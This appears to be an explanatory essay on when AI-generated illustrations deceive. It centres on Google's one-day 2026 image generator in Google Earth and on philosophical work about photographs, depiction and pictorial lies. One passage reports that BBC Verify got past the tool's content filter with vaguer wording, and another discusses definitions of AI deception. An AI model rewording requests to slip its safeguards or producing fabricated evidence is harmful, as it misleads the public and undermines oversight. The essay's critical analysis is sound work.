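# When an AI-Generated Illustration Deceives: Depiction, Evidence and Disclosure

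## What a picture shows and what it is taken to prove

An AI-generated illustration is a picture produced from a written instruction by an image model, a computer program trained on a very large number of pictures. It can look like a photograph even when it shows an event that never happened. Some of these illustrations deceive people, but many do not. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the philosophy of lying, of how news photography has handled the same problem, and, more recently, of the law.

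A tool that Google offered for about a day in 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. On 30 July, Google added an image model, Nano Banana 2, to the web version of Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite, aerial and three-dimensional imagery. Users zoomed in on a place, clicked "create image" and typed what they wanted to see. The launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggested five uses. For example, teachers could ask for a "hyper-realistic view" of the ruins of Pompeii as the town looked in 78 A.D., the year before Vesuvius buried it, and architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops.

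Other people tried grimmer prompts the same day. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who investigates using publicly available sources, asked for refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. The tool blocked none of these requests, he said in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's reporters made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. The tool did have some filter, but BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, got past it with slightly vaguer wording, according to Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July.

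### Google's defence and the reply

Google defended the design while withdrawing it. In a statement reprinted in The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026), Google said that other users never saw the generated pictures on the shared map and that watermarks identified the pictures as AI-made. Google's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, listed a visible and an invisible mark, and warned users that they could not download the pictures or share them directly outside Google Earth.

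But people shared screenshots, which don't require a download button. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reported that the pictures had only invisible marks. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* agrees with Google that there was a visible mark, and adds that it was easy to crop out. To find the invisible mark, viewers had to check the picture with another Google product. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), objected that casual viewers will not do this, so the defence leaves checking to the people least likely to do it. anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, grant that watermarks are useful, but object that Google put a generator inside Google Earth, which journalists, human rights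 investigators and even courts rely on as a stable record.

Some of the alarm went too far. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quoted a widely followed X account that wrote of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery". A feature that lasted a day can hardly have done that much. The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* pointed out that anyone can already alter a Google Earth screenshot with Photoshop or another AI tool. The feature made forgery quicker and made it possible inside the program that people use to catch forgeries.

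### Three questions about one picture

Google and its critics were partly answering different questions. For example, one can ask what van Ess's picture of the Gaza hospital depicts, how it was made, and what someone presents it as showing.

The picture depicts a hospital with a crater beside it. A picture depicts something by showing it, whether or not the thing exists or happened, so a painting of a unicorn depicts its subject just as a passport photo does. Depicting something is not in itself dishonest, whether the subject is the crater or Pompeii's crowded street.

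An ordinary satellite photograph is a trace of the ground it shows, because light from that ground formed it and different ground would have left a different image. (The philosopher Kendall Walton goes further and holds that we literally see things through photographs of them, a thesis known as transparency.) Investigators constantly rely on this causal link. Van Ess, quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran*, stresses that every frame in Google's record has a date, which lets an investigator prove when something appeared on the ground. In 2014 the Russian Defence Ministry presented satellite images about the downing of flight MH17. According to Deepfake Watch, the investigative group Bellingcat compared them with Google Earth's dated archive and showed in 2015 that they were fabrications.

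An image model generates a picture without recording a scene. In diffusion, a widely used method, developers add random speckle, called noise, to pictures paired with descriptions and have the model predict which part of the result is noise. They adjust the model's internal numbers slightly after each error until it can remove noise in a way that fits a description. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt, removes some of the predicted noise, and repeats this until a clean picture remains. The words "bomb crater" steer every step towards patterns that accompanied similar words in training, so the result does not record light from a real crater, and a different random start would give a different image of a crater. The model can also receive a reference picture in numerical form along with the words. It then keeps much of that picture's layout and light and changes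 what the prompt specifies. In Google Earth, the reference was the map view on the user's screen, which the tool captured when the user clicked the button.

The hospital picture therefore combines streets and roofs derived from real overhead imagery with a crater derived from a sentence. The Map Room quotes Van Ess describing the invented thing as "welded to genuine coordinates". This combination makes such a picture treacherous, because a careful viewer who compares the street plan with another map will find that it matches, and may take the match as confirming the crater too.

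Two copies of the same picture can be presented as showing completely different things. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists used the tool to draw a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, then published the result with a caption saying which was which. Nobody who read the caption was misled about Russian silos. If the same picture were posted on social media as a newly discovered launch site, it would be a forgery. Even without a caption, a screenshot can pass for a view of the map. Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* observes that the generated pictures used Google Earth's visual language, with its familiar angles and recognisable surroundings, and so took on some of the map's credibility.

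An earlier fake shows how much the three answers can differ. A forger took a real Google Earth view, dated 10 February 2025, of the base in Bahrain where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters, and added AI-generated damage. According to Deepfake Watch, the picture circulated as a strike on a facility in Qatar and drew 950,000 views before fact-checkers dealt with it; the parked cars were in exactly the same positions as in the original. The base was real, the damage was invented and the caption named the wrong country. NPR reported that real satellite images later showed damage to the Bahrain base, but not the damage in the fake. A viewer who concluded from the fake only that something had hit the base in Bahrain would have been right, even though the picture was no evidence of it.

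Google's two arguments concern its watermark and keeping generated pictures off the shared map. A viewer who looks for the watermark can learn how the picture was made, and keeping generated pictures off the map limits what Google itself presents as a record. But neither measure controls what a stranger says the screenshot shows.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Whether the stranger lies, deceives or merely misleads depends on how we define those terms. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional account, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else, believing it false and intending the other to believe it true. A statement in this sense requires conventional signs, such as words or a nod. A picture works by resemblance, so on this account posting one without words is not lying, even if it leaves a false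 impression.

Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Resemblance can be enough to do this, without any statement, and so can a true remark that implies something untrue. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so a forger whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive. Thomas Carson and others use "mislead" more broadly, for causing a false belief whether or not one means to.

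Some of the changes philosophers have proposed to the traditional definition of deception matter for pictures. Carson drops the requirement that the deceiver think the belief false. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. The same would be true of someone who posts a fake picture of a strike as fact without knowing or caring whether it is genuine. Another proposal requires that the deceiver produce the evidence that convinces the victim. Under this proposal, a man who writes a bogus book about vampires in England deceives the reader who believes it, but a man who only gets someone to read such a book does not. For images, that would excuse everyone who knowingly forwards another person's fake. This seems too lenient, because a person who forwards a picture as news usually vouches for it, and the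 vouching is new evidence.

All of these definitions require intention. The dictionary definition of "deceive", "to cause to believe what is false", omits it. The standard objection is that this definition is far too broad, because it counts as deceivers a white object that looks red in a certain light and a speaker whose honest remark about a talk on "Lewis" leaves a listener expecting the wrong Lewis.

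Researchers who study deception by AI systems have found an effect-based definition attractive because it doesn't require them to decide whether a machine intends anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats a signal as deceptive when the receiver's belief is inconsistent with the sender's, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the sender. An image model that draws a crater on request does not evidently gain from a stranger's mistake about Gaza, so it is hard to call the model the deceiver even under a definition with no test of intent.

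Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that effects alone cannot show what produced them. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to disclose the trade. A quarter of the time it trades without disclosing it and appears to be cheating, though nothing in it is aimed at influencing anyone's beliefs. He concludes that when a person maliciously uses a model to produce misleading content, the deceptive objective is the person's, unless the model itself selects the misleading behaviour for its expected effect.

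We can judge intention without knowing an agent's inner states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intended an outcome if they would have chosen differently had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. A propagandist who wants the public to think Kharg Island is burning would not bother making a picture if the public were sure to think so regardless, so the false belief was the purpose. NPR's reporters made a picture of the same fire to find out what the tool allowed, and they would have made it even if the public were already certain to believe in the fire.

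Intention matters a great deal for blame. It matters much less to the person who now believes that the oil terminal is on fire, because that belief is just as false if somebody posted the picture as a joke. It is useful to keep both words, with "mislead" for the effect and "deceive" for when someone intends it.

People can also deceive without a fake image. Van Ess pointed out, in a note that Hong quotes, that an official faced with a real photograph of an atrocity can now dismiss it as AI-generated. If people believe the official, they wrongly think the photograph is fake, and the official has deceived them in the traditional sense.

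### Six kinds of picture

Most of the ways pictures mislead are older than image models. Six kinds come up often, and they raise different problems.

- A staged photograph is a real photograph of a scene that someone arranged for the camera. A mayor shakes a visitor's hand a second time because the photographer missed the first handshake.
- A composite joins parts of several pictures into one. The German broadcaster DW examined a supposed satellite view of the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar, in which the layout of the oil tanks was real and someone had added cloned plumes of smoke, all at nearly the same stage.
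- A fabricated image looks like a record of an event but does not come from it, like the AI-generated damage at the Bahrain base.
- In a re-enactment, a performance stands in for a past event. Actors play out a bank robbery for a crime programme, or a model generates the scene.
- A reconstruction shows something that no camera recorded, inferred from evidence and completed by guesswork. Google's Pompeii is one: the ruins supply the ground plan, and the model supplies the crowd.
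- A generic illustration stands for a kind of thing or event, as when an article about flood insurance carries a picture of a flooded street that is no street in particular.

These kinds overlap. The Bahrain fake is both a composite and a fabrication, and a generated re-enactment may contain much reconstruction. A picture's kind also doesn't determine whether it misleads anyone. The picture of the mayor's second handshake is a real trace of that handshake, but it can still give readers a wrong idea of when the two people met and how warmly. The Pompeii street is not a trace of Roman life, and pupils will know that no camera was there in 78 A.D. But Google's suggested prompt asked for what the ruins "looked like", and a class that takes the phrase literally may believe details that the model made up.

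## Whether generated images share what makes photographs evidence

A photograph of a politician having lunch with a known criminal may convince people that she is corrupt, when a drawing of the same lunch would not. Abell gives this example in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, along with that of the Tasmanian tiger. Photographs convince us that this extinct animal once lived, though we might doubt an early zoologist's drawing of an equally strange one. The obvious explanation is that photographs are traces of what they show. But philosophers disagree about which properties make a trace trustworthy, and generated images have some of the properties they have proposed.

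### Walton's argument

The most discussed proposal is the transparency thesis. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) argues that we see people and things through photographs of them, even relatives who have died. A woman looking at an old photograph of her dead grandmother knows that her grandmother isn't in the room. But on this view she sees her grandmother by looking at the print, as an astronomer sees a distant star by looking through a telescope.

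The argument starts with ordinary sight, which depends on what is in front of the viewer. If a cup on the table were red instead of blue, a person looking at it would have a different visual experience, whatever she believed about the cup. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. A photograph depends on its scene in the same way. If the grandmother had smiled, the photograph would have shown a smile, even if the photographer hadn't noticed it.

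Like a photograph, a painting may depend on its sitter, since a faithful portraitist would paint a smile if the sitter smiled. But the painting depends on the sitter through the painter's beliefs, so a painter who mistook a grimace for a smile would paint a smile. Walton concludes that we see things through photographs but not through paintings.

However, independence from belief is not enough. Walton imagines a machine that detects the light from a scene and prints a description in words. Nobody's beliefs affect the print-out, yet someone who reads it does not see the scene. Walton explains the difference by the mistakes people make. A reader can confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, because the words are alike. Someone who looks at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to confuse it with a barn.

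Walton therefore has two requirements. A picture must depend on its scene independently of what its maker believes (the belief condition), and it must invite the same sorts of mistakes as sight (the error condition). Wilson notes in *Photography*, a survey of the field, that Walton offers these as necessary conditions and doesn't claim they are sufficient. They group photographs with mirrors and telescopes and exclude paintings and verbal descriptions.

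Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that the dependence survives copying. In the 1890s McClure's Magazine printed a halftone of a photograph of a daguerreotype of the young Abraham Lincoln, and if we can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, we can see him in the magazine. Vivian Mizrahi's *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), which defends Walton, extends the argument to digital cameras, because each pixel varies with the light that the lens selects. Composites are more awkward. If someone pastes a photograph of a funny hat onto one of Lincoln, then on Walton's view we see Lincoln and a hat, but we do not see Lincoln wearing the hat.

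### Location, and another explanation of photographic evidence

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll object that people learn where things are by seeing them. A person who sees a cup knows roughly where it is in relation to herself, but she can't learn where Lincoln is from a photograph of him. Walton replied with the case of someone who sees a carnation through a long series of mirrors. She has no idea in which direction the flower lies, but she still sees it, since everyone in the debate agrees that we see things in mirrors.

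Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, try to save the objection by basing it on information instead of beliefs. A person who is doubtful or confused may have no beliefs about where a carnation is and still see it. Cohen and Meskin therefore require only that the visual process carry information about location, whether or not the viewer uses it. By information they mean an objective probabilistic link, like the one between a thermometer and the temperature of its room. If the carnation moved in relation to the viewer, the image in the mirrors would change. But if a woman carries a photograph of her grandmother across the room, her position in relation to her grandmother changes and the photograph stays the same. Cohen and Meskin conclude that we do not see through photographs.

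*Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* holds that an image can carry information about location even if the view doesn't change whenever the viewer moves. Magnus thinks the remaining disagreement is mainly about the word "see", and that either way Walton is right that photographs, like sight, do not depend on an artist's beliefs.

Transparency alone would not make photographs good evidence. Walton allows that even a fuzzy, badly exposed snapshot puts us in contact with its subject, but such a snapshot may prove very little. Cohen and Meskin's two-part explanation of why photographs are good evidence does not depend on transparency.

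People give photographs weight as evidence partly because photographs carry information about how things looked without carrying any about where those things are in relation to the viewer. People can therefore use them far from the scene and long afterwards. A camera can also record a place where nobody is looking. But an accurate portrait carries information about looks too, and people do not give it the same weight. The difference also depends on what viewers believe. They recognise photographs as photographs and believe that these generally carry such information, whereas they recognise an accurate portrait only as a painting, which they believe may or may not be accurate. Where a kind of drawing has a reputation for accuracy, as bird illustrations have among birdwatchers, viewers trust it much as they trust photographs.

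Dan Cavedon-Taylor objected that this account joins two incompatible ideas of epistemic value, and Cohen and Meskin take up his objection in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*. Generated images are a reason to keep both parts, because they can prompt the belief without carrying the information. Before image models existed, Cohen and Meskin made the similar point that viewers will give too much weight to an altered photograph and too little to a photograph they mistake for a painting. They also thought that viewers' trust in photographs was historically contingent. Photographers had always been able to doctor their pictures but had mostly chosen not to, and Cohen and Meskin thought cheap digital editing might change what viewers believe.

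### A newer theory of photography

Walton treats the camera as an automatic recorder. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?*, contrasts this orthodox view with a newer theory, on which a photograph is an image whose history includes a "photographic event", the recording of information from a pattern of light. On this theory, what people do before or after that event can also be part of photography.

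Wilson, whose earlier work became the basis of the theory, argues in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing* (2022) that exposure alone does not produce a picture. Light leaves tiny specks of metal on film, or electrical charges on a digital sensor, which the camera turns into a file. Wilson calls the result a register. A person or a program must still make a visible image from it, and Costello notes that the same data could be turned into sound instead. People can intervene at either stage. Vincent Duault made a self-portrait by exposing photographic paper through a negative and then painting the developer on with his fingers, which produced contour lines and left large gaps. Wilson counts the result as fully a photograph, but not as a record of the scene. In her view, a photograph is a record only if nobody shaped its content anywhere between exposure and the final image.

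If photographs are not records by nature, their reliability needs another explanation. Dominic Lopes, another proponent of the theory, attributes it to the institutions that use photographs. Police forces and newspapers need accurate pictures, so they restrict what people may do to them. The restrictions vary with the purpose. Press codes forbid manipulation, but astronomers and doctors routinely add arbitrary colours to tell gases or tissues apart, which makes their pictures more useful as evidence.

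Costello doubts that Lopes can say when a picture stops being a photograph of its original scene. He imagines the painter Gerhard Richter projecting a postcard of Cologne Cathedral onto a canvas, painting in the image, and then scraping and smearing the paint until little but grey remains. The canvas's history includes a photographic event, but nobody could learn anything about the cathedral from the finished painting.

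Generated images raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because training sets contain so many photographs. The artist Joan Fontcuberta has proposed calling them "algorithmic photography". In an article for PetaPixel (2026), Boris Eldagsen and Miles Astray, whose work Fontcuberta discusses, called this reasoning logically inconsistent. Eldagsen entered a generated image in a photography competition in 2023, and Astray entered a photograph in the AI category of a different competition in 2024.

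What an image is called settles little about its value as evidence. Despite the finger-painting, Duault's print began with light from Duault's face, whereas the crater in van Ess's picture of the Gaza hospital was derived from pictures of other craters.

### Lincoln in a funny hat

Magnus gave the image model Stable Diffusion the prompt "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate". It produced a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom pom, or perhaps a glow, on the back of his head, though there is no historical evidence that he wore such a thing. Magnus argues that the picture still meets Walton's belief condition. He typed a name and took the first result, so his beliefs about Lincoln's face had no effect on the picture. The engineers' beliefs about algorithms and data shaped the program, but their beliefs about Lincoln's face didn't affect the picture either.

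The picture also seems to depend on Lincoln. If he had lost his nose as a boy, photographs of him would have shown it, and a model trained on those photographs would probably draw a different nose. A photograph of a photograph still depends on the original subject, and Magnus sees a model that draws on photographs as a more complicated case of the same thing. The training set probably also includes paintings of Lincoln, which bring in a little of the painters' beliefs, but somebody could build a model that used only photographs. A user who generates many versions and keeps the one that fits her idea of Lincoln also brings in her own beliefs, though Magnus didn't do that.

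He nonetheless denies that we see Lincoln in the picture as we see him in a photograph. He had raised the puzzle in a 2022 blog post, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx*, but did not reach an answer he was happy with. In a sequel, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, he says he then reread Walton for a class and came across the error condition, which he had forgotten.

An image model is roughly Walton's describing machine in reverse. It turns words into a picture, so it is open to verbal mistakes. When Magnus changed the name in his prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture did not look much like Lincoln, though the hat was more conspicuous. Another model, Midjourney, reliably drew Karl Marx when given his name, but for "karl marks" it produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. People do not make this kind of mistake when they look at Marx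 or at a photograph of him.

These tests date from 2022 and 2023, and a newer system that has a language model interpret the prompt first would probably work out who "Ehbruham Lynkon" is. The weakness would remain, because the image would still be linked to Lincoln through a word. "Lincoln" is also the name of an English city and a make of car, so a program could draw the wrong one, a mistake nobody would make by looking at them.

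The error condition is less useful when the user supplies a picture as well as words. The Google Earth tool started from the map view on the screen. If it turned a blurred shed into a house, that would be the sort of mistake people make when looking, so the error condition can't explain why the tool's output was poor evidence.

### From a face to an event

Magnus's claim about the nose is plausible, but it relies on Lincoln being famous enough that many photographs of him exist with his name attached. For an obscure person, the model could produce an equally sharp face that did not depend on that person at all, and a viewer could not tell the two cases apart by looking. Even Lincoln's face in the generated picture may combine photographs from several years, so it need not show how he looked on any particular day, as the 1861 photograph that Magnus prints for comparison does.

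The hat in Magnus's picture doesn't depend on Lincoln. If he had worn a pom pom every evening with no camera present, the picture would have been the same. We therefore have to apply the belief condition to one feature at a time, as Walton does with the pasted hat.

Most fabricated events are like the hat. Don Fallis, whose work Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, summarises, uses a measure of information from Brian Skyrms that makes the point exact. A signal R carries the information that S is true if

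P(R | S) > P(R | not S),

that is, if the signal is more likely when S is true than when S is false. The greater the difference, the more information the signal carries. Let S be that a bomb has left a crater beside a certain hospital, and let R be a picture showing one. A satellite camera will very probably produce R if the crater is there and very probably won't if it isn't. An image model with the prompt "bomb crater" is equally likely to produce R either way, so the two probabilities are the same and the picture carries no information about S.

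A generated picture might still depend on an event through the model's training data. If the training set held thousands of captioned photographs of one famous explosion, a picture of that explosion could depend on how it looked, much as the Lincoln picture depends on his face. But a picture cannot depend in this way on an event that nobody photographed, or one that happened after the developers assembled the training set, and those are the cases where people most want a picture to show what happened.

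A generated image can also depend on the event through the person who writes the prompt. A witness who saw the crater might ask for a picture of it, and would not have asked if there had been no crater. But that dependence passes through the witness's beliefs, as it does in a painting. If she misremembers which side of the building was hit, the picture will be wrong too. Her picture therefore fails the belief condition with respect to the event, even if every roof in it comes from a real satellite photograph.

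### Perceptual and testimonial knowledge

Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically based knowledge*, distinguishes photographs from handmade pictures by the kind of knowledge they provide. Photographs give perceptual knowledge, which we get by looking, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge, which we get by taking someone's word. A painting can pass on only what the painter knew, but a photograph can show something the photographer never noticed. Cavedon-Taylor adds that people believe what they see in photographs unless they have a reason to doubt it.

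An argument by Richard Moran, quoted in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, supports the distinction. If we learn that a photographer isn't presenting a picture as a true record of what happened in a park, the photograph is still as good a document as before. But if we learn that a speaker wasn't asserting what she seemed to be telling us, we lose our reason to believe it.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep testimony honest, partly by exposing false statements. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed otherwise. People also speak more carefully when they know someone may be recording. Convincing fakes weaken both effects. Rini suggests that still photographs may already have gone "from vehicles of perceptual knowledge to mere testimonial knowledge", since a viewer must now trust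 whoever presents the picture.

Fallis's measure shows how fakes can weaken the evidence that genuine recordings provide. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an oil terminal is on fire. If a realistic picture of the fire would appear 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 1 per cent of the time when there isn't, seeing it should raise her estimate to about 91 per cent. If forgers raise that 1 per cent to 30 per cent, the same picture should raise her estimate only to 25 per cent. Fallis compares this to harmless king snakes that mimic the stripes of the venomous coral snake. As mimics become more common, the stripes become weaker evidence that a snake is venomous.

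Magnus replies that Rini conflates whether we should believe photographs by default with whether they give perceptual knowledge. Official blueprints may be accurate enough that we should believe them by default, yet a blueprint still conveys what its drafter believed. Conversely, a person may need someone's word that a picture is an unedited photograph without needing anyone's word about what it shows. She could also investigate the picture's history herself.

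This seems right about photographs, but it does not remove Rini's practical worry, which Magnus deliberately sets aside. Someone scrolling through social media rarely investigates a picture's history. The reply also does not support treating a generated image as evidence, because a viewer who traces the crater picture back to its origin will find a prompt.

### Depiction without a maker's intention

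The argument about Lincoln assumes that Magnus's picture depicts him, but many philosophers would first ask who intended it to. On their "intentional standard of correctness", a picture depicts a thing only if its maker had a relevant intention about its appearing there. Wilson reports Currie's example of paint that spills onto a canvas and happens to resemble Durham Cathedral. Currie calls this a fool's painting and says that it depicts nothing. He treats photographs differently, because a camera triggered by accident still produces a representation of whatever was in front of it.

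*Deepfakes and depiction*, a paper in the journal Synthese, argues that the intentional standard applies to deepfakes because their makers have about as much control over them as people have over drawings and paintings. This is reasonable when someone puts one politician's face on another's body and adjusts the result until it looks right, but less convincing when someone types a few words and takes the first picture. Magnus, for example, asked for a funny hat, and nothing suggests that he had a pom pom in mind.

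Masotti (2026, forthcoming in Philosophical Studies) argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard. He considers three responses and finds none satisfactory.

- Depiction might not require intention at all. What a picture depicts could depend, for example, on what it resembles. Masotti argues that synthetic images also provide serious counterexamples to theories of this type, which already had well-known problems. (A portrait of one identical twin resembles the other just as closely.)
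- Depiction might require a different intention from the one philosophers have had in mind. One could look to the engineers, or to the people who captioned the training pictures, though someone who wrote "Abraham Lincoln" under a portrait had no intention about a later picture with a pom pom. Masotti doubts the versions he examines.
- Synthetic images might depict nothing. This avoids the counterexamples, but Masotti points out that it has counterintuitive consequences, including for our ethical practices. For instance, Cavedon-Taylor's survey describes an argument by Adrianne de Ruiter that a deepfake can harm the person it portrays even if nobody circulates it. That complaint is hard to state if the deepfake portrays no one.

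We can judge most cases of deception without choosing among these views. Viewers recognised the naval base in the Bahrain fake, or thought they recognised one in Qatar, and formed false beliefs about it whether or not the picture counts as depicting anything. Intention does matter to what someone uses a picture to assert, but the relevant intention is that of the person who posts it.

### The look of a trace

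Viewers often have to judge what kind of picture they are seeing by its look alone. In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Crippen describes an experiment in which participants saw two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. They identified both painted men as "Jesus", although the two looked different, but mostly tried to name the actors in the stills. Crippen's explanation is that people take a photograph to show someone who stood in front of a camera. The result is only suggestive, since the participants may simply have known the actors' faces, but it fits Cohen and Meskin's claim that viewers sort pictures into types and trust them accordingly.

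People give a photorealistic illustration the trust they give photographs. Some digital fakes imitate lens flare, blurring and overexposure, which photographers used to regard mostly as defects. Gallo, in *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, observes that such images circulate as photographs in journalism and politics although nobody photographed anything. She also draws on research in which people failed to recognise synthetic content specifically when its elements were familiar. A hospital roof is a familiar element, as is a bomb crater to anyone who follows the news.

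The picture itself supports much less. It may be a fair guide to what craters look like, as a textbook illustration would be, but it adds no evidence that this hospital has one beyond the word of the person who posted it. A viewer who would not believe that person's written report has no better reason to believe the picture.

Crippen expects some of the harm to fade once people stop assuming that photograph-like pictures are true. That would protect viewers from fakes, but it would also make them less ready to believe genuine photographs. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce our ability to show one another things, even if they give us new ways of telling. A resident with a genuine photograph of a crater could still prove where it came from, but only if she had kept the original file and could find someone willing to check it.

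## How a picture can state something false

Anyone who believes a generated picture of an event is relying on the person who posted it, even if that person wrote nothing. But it isn't obvious that posting a picture without words counts as claiming something. The same doubt arises with doctored photographs. On 9 August 1997 the British newspaper The Mirror printed a front-page photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed facing each other and about to kiss. In the unedited photograph, Fayed was facing a different direction. The picture misled readers who believed it, but philosophers disagree about whether the newspaper lied to them.

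Most definitions of lying require an assertion. Many of them exclude pictorial assertion, which means using a picture to commit oneself to the truth of a claim.

### Why many definitions exclude pictures

In a loose sense, "lying" covers most insincere acts. In *How pictures can lie*, an Oxford University Press essay on the Mirror photograph, the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn imagines packing his bags at the window and leaving the house so that his neighbours will think he is going on a journey. He has lied to them in the loose sense. In the narrower sense, he has only misled them, because he never told them he was going on a journey.

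Philosophers usually want to define the narrower sense of "lying". A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she is lying. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", she misleads the woman just as badly, but most people would say she hasn't lied.

The most common way to separate the two answers is to require that a liar say something she believes to be false, in the sense of uttering a sentence that means it. The doctor's second sentence means only that the son was fine yesterday, and the woman infers the rest herself. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* lists Don Fallis, Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Andreas Stokke among the defenders of this approach. In Stokke's version, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false and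 proposes that everyone in the conversation take it as given.

A photograph contains no sentence, so these definitions exclude it, as the traditional account of lying does. Carson and Fallis state that liars must use language. On their definitions, The Mirror misled its readers but did not lie to them with the photograph. Excluding pictures looks more like a by-product of the language requirement than a considered view, since the requirement matters mainly in cases like the doctor's, where both answers are in words.

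### Viebahn's case for pictorial lies

Viebahn first argues that the requirement is too strict even for language. Ada, a gardener who has had a terrible crop, tells Bill, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears." Nobody will take the sentence literally, yet she seems to have lied about her crop. Manuel García-Carpintero replies that this metaphor is so worn that the words may simply mean a great crop. That reply is harder to extend to some similar cases, such as a host who says there is "tons of food left" when the guests have eaten everything.

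Ordinary speakers don't restrict lying to statements either. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), participants counted as lies some questions that presupposed something the speaker believed to be false. "Did you know that John had a Mercedes?" is such a question if the speaker knows that John's car is another make.

Viebahn's main example of a pictorial lie involves no words. Martha wants Nora to think that Oscar and Paula kissed, which they never did. She doctors a photograph to show them kissing and sends it to Nora without comment, and Nora believes it. Viebahn gives three reasons for calling this a lie in the narrow sense.

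One reason is that people would naturally say Martha lied about Oscar and Paula kissing. Another is the contrast with a case in which Martha only misleads. Suppose Oscar and Paula have moved into the same flat but are not a couple, and Martha sends Nora accurate photographs of them carrying boxes through the door, hoping Nora will conclude that they are. This case seems to differ from the doctored kiss in the same way that the doctor's two answers differ.

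The third reason is deniability. If someone accuses the doctor of lying, she can reply, pedantically but truthfully, that she never claimed the son was fine, only that he had been fine the day before. Martha can defend the photographs of the boxes in the same way, because they show only two people moving in. She has no such defence for the kiss. According to Viebahn, The Mirror had none either, because by printing the edited photograph it claimed that the couple were facing each other and about to kiss when the photographer took the original.

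Viebahn explains deniability in terms of commitment. On his definition, a person lies if she performs a communicative act with a certain content, intends to communicate that content to someone, commits herself to it, and believes it false. The definition doesn't require the act to involve words. Someone who misleads conveys the false content without committing herself to it.

It also does not mention an intention to deceive. Carson describes a dean who has conclusive evidence that a student cheated. The student denies it anyway, because the dean punishes only those who confess. Many philosophers think the student lies, although he has no hope of fooling anyone. By the same reasoning, a government could lie without deceiving anyone if it published a doctored photograph after everyone had seen the original.

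Under this definition, a lie can also turn out to be true. If Oscar and Paula had kissed without Martha's knowledge, her picture would still be a lie, though Carson would call it only an attempted lie. When Wiegmann and colleagues tested a spoken case of this kind in 2016, a clear majority chose the answer that the speaker "actually did lie although what he said turned out to be true". The same can happen with generated pictures, since a forger who invents damage to a building may later learn that the building really was hit.

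Jessica Pepp objects that people who merely mislead sometimes seem to take on commitments too. In the doctor's case, the mother asks whether her son is well. The doctor answers about yesterday but seems to vouch for the son's health today, and the mother would be right to feel betrayed.

García-Carpintero agrees that Martha lies about the kiss. He would keep the requirement that liars say something, but widen "saying" to include what a picture makes explicit. The doctored photograph makes the kiss explicit, while the photographs of the boxes only hint at a romance. He is also sceptical about deniability as a test. Martha could protest that she was only resending a picture someone had sent her. Viebahn finds this unconvincing because Martha doctored the picture herself. But liars can also make excuses for plain sentences. A man who said "I'm not going to the party" and then went can insist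 he was only reporting his plans at the time.

Deniability is therefore better judged by how good an excuse is than by whether one exists. The dispute makes little difference for the pictures in Viebahn's examples, because both philosophers count the kiss as a lie and the boxes as merely misleading.

### What 623 people called a lie

Both sides agree that a definition of lying should fit the way ordinary people use the word. Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023), in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, therefore gave 623 participants short stories about insincere communication. Some stories described standard spoken lies, and others true but misleading remarks. The pictorial stories were similarly divided between those in which a character used a picture as Martha uses the doctored kiss and those in which a character used one as she uses the boxes. The possible pictorial lies also included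 accurate photographs that a character passed off as showing something else. Each pictorial story came with its picture, and participants could answer that the character had misled someone without lying.

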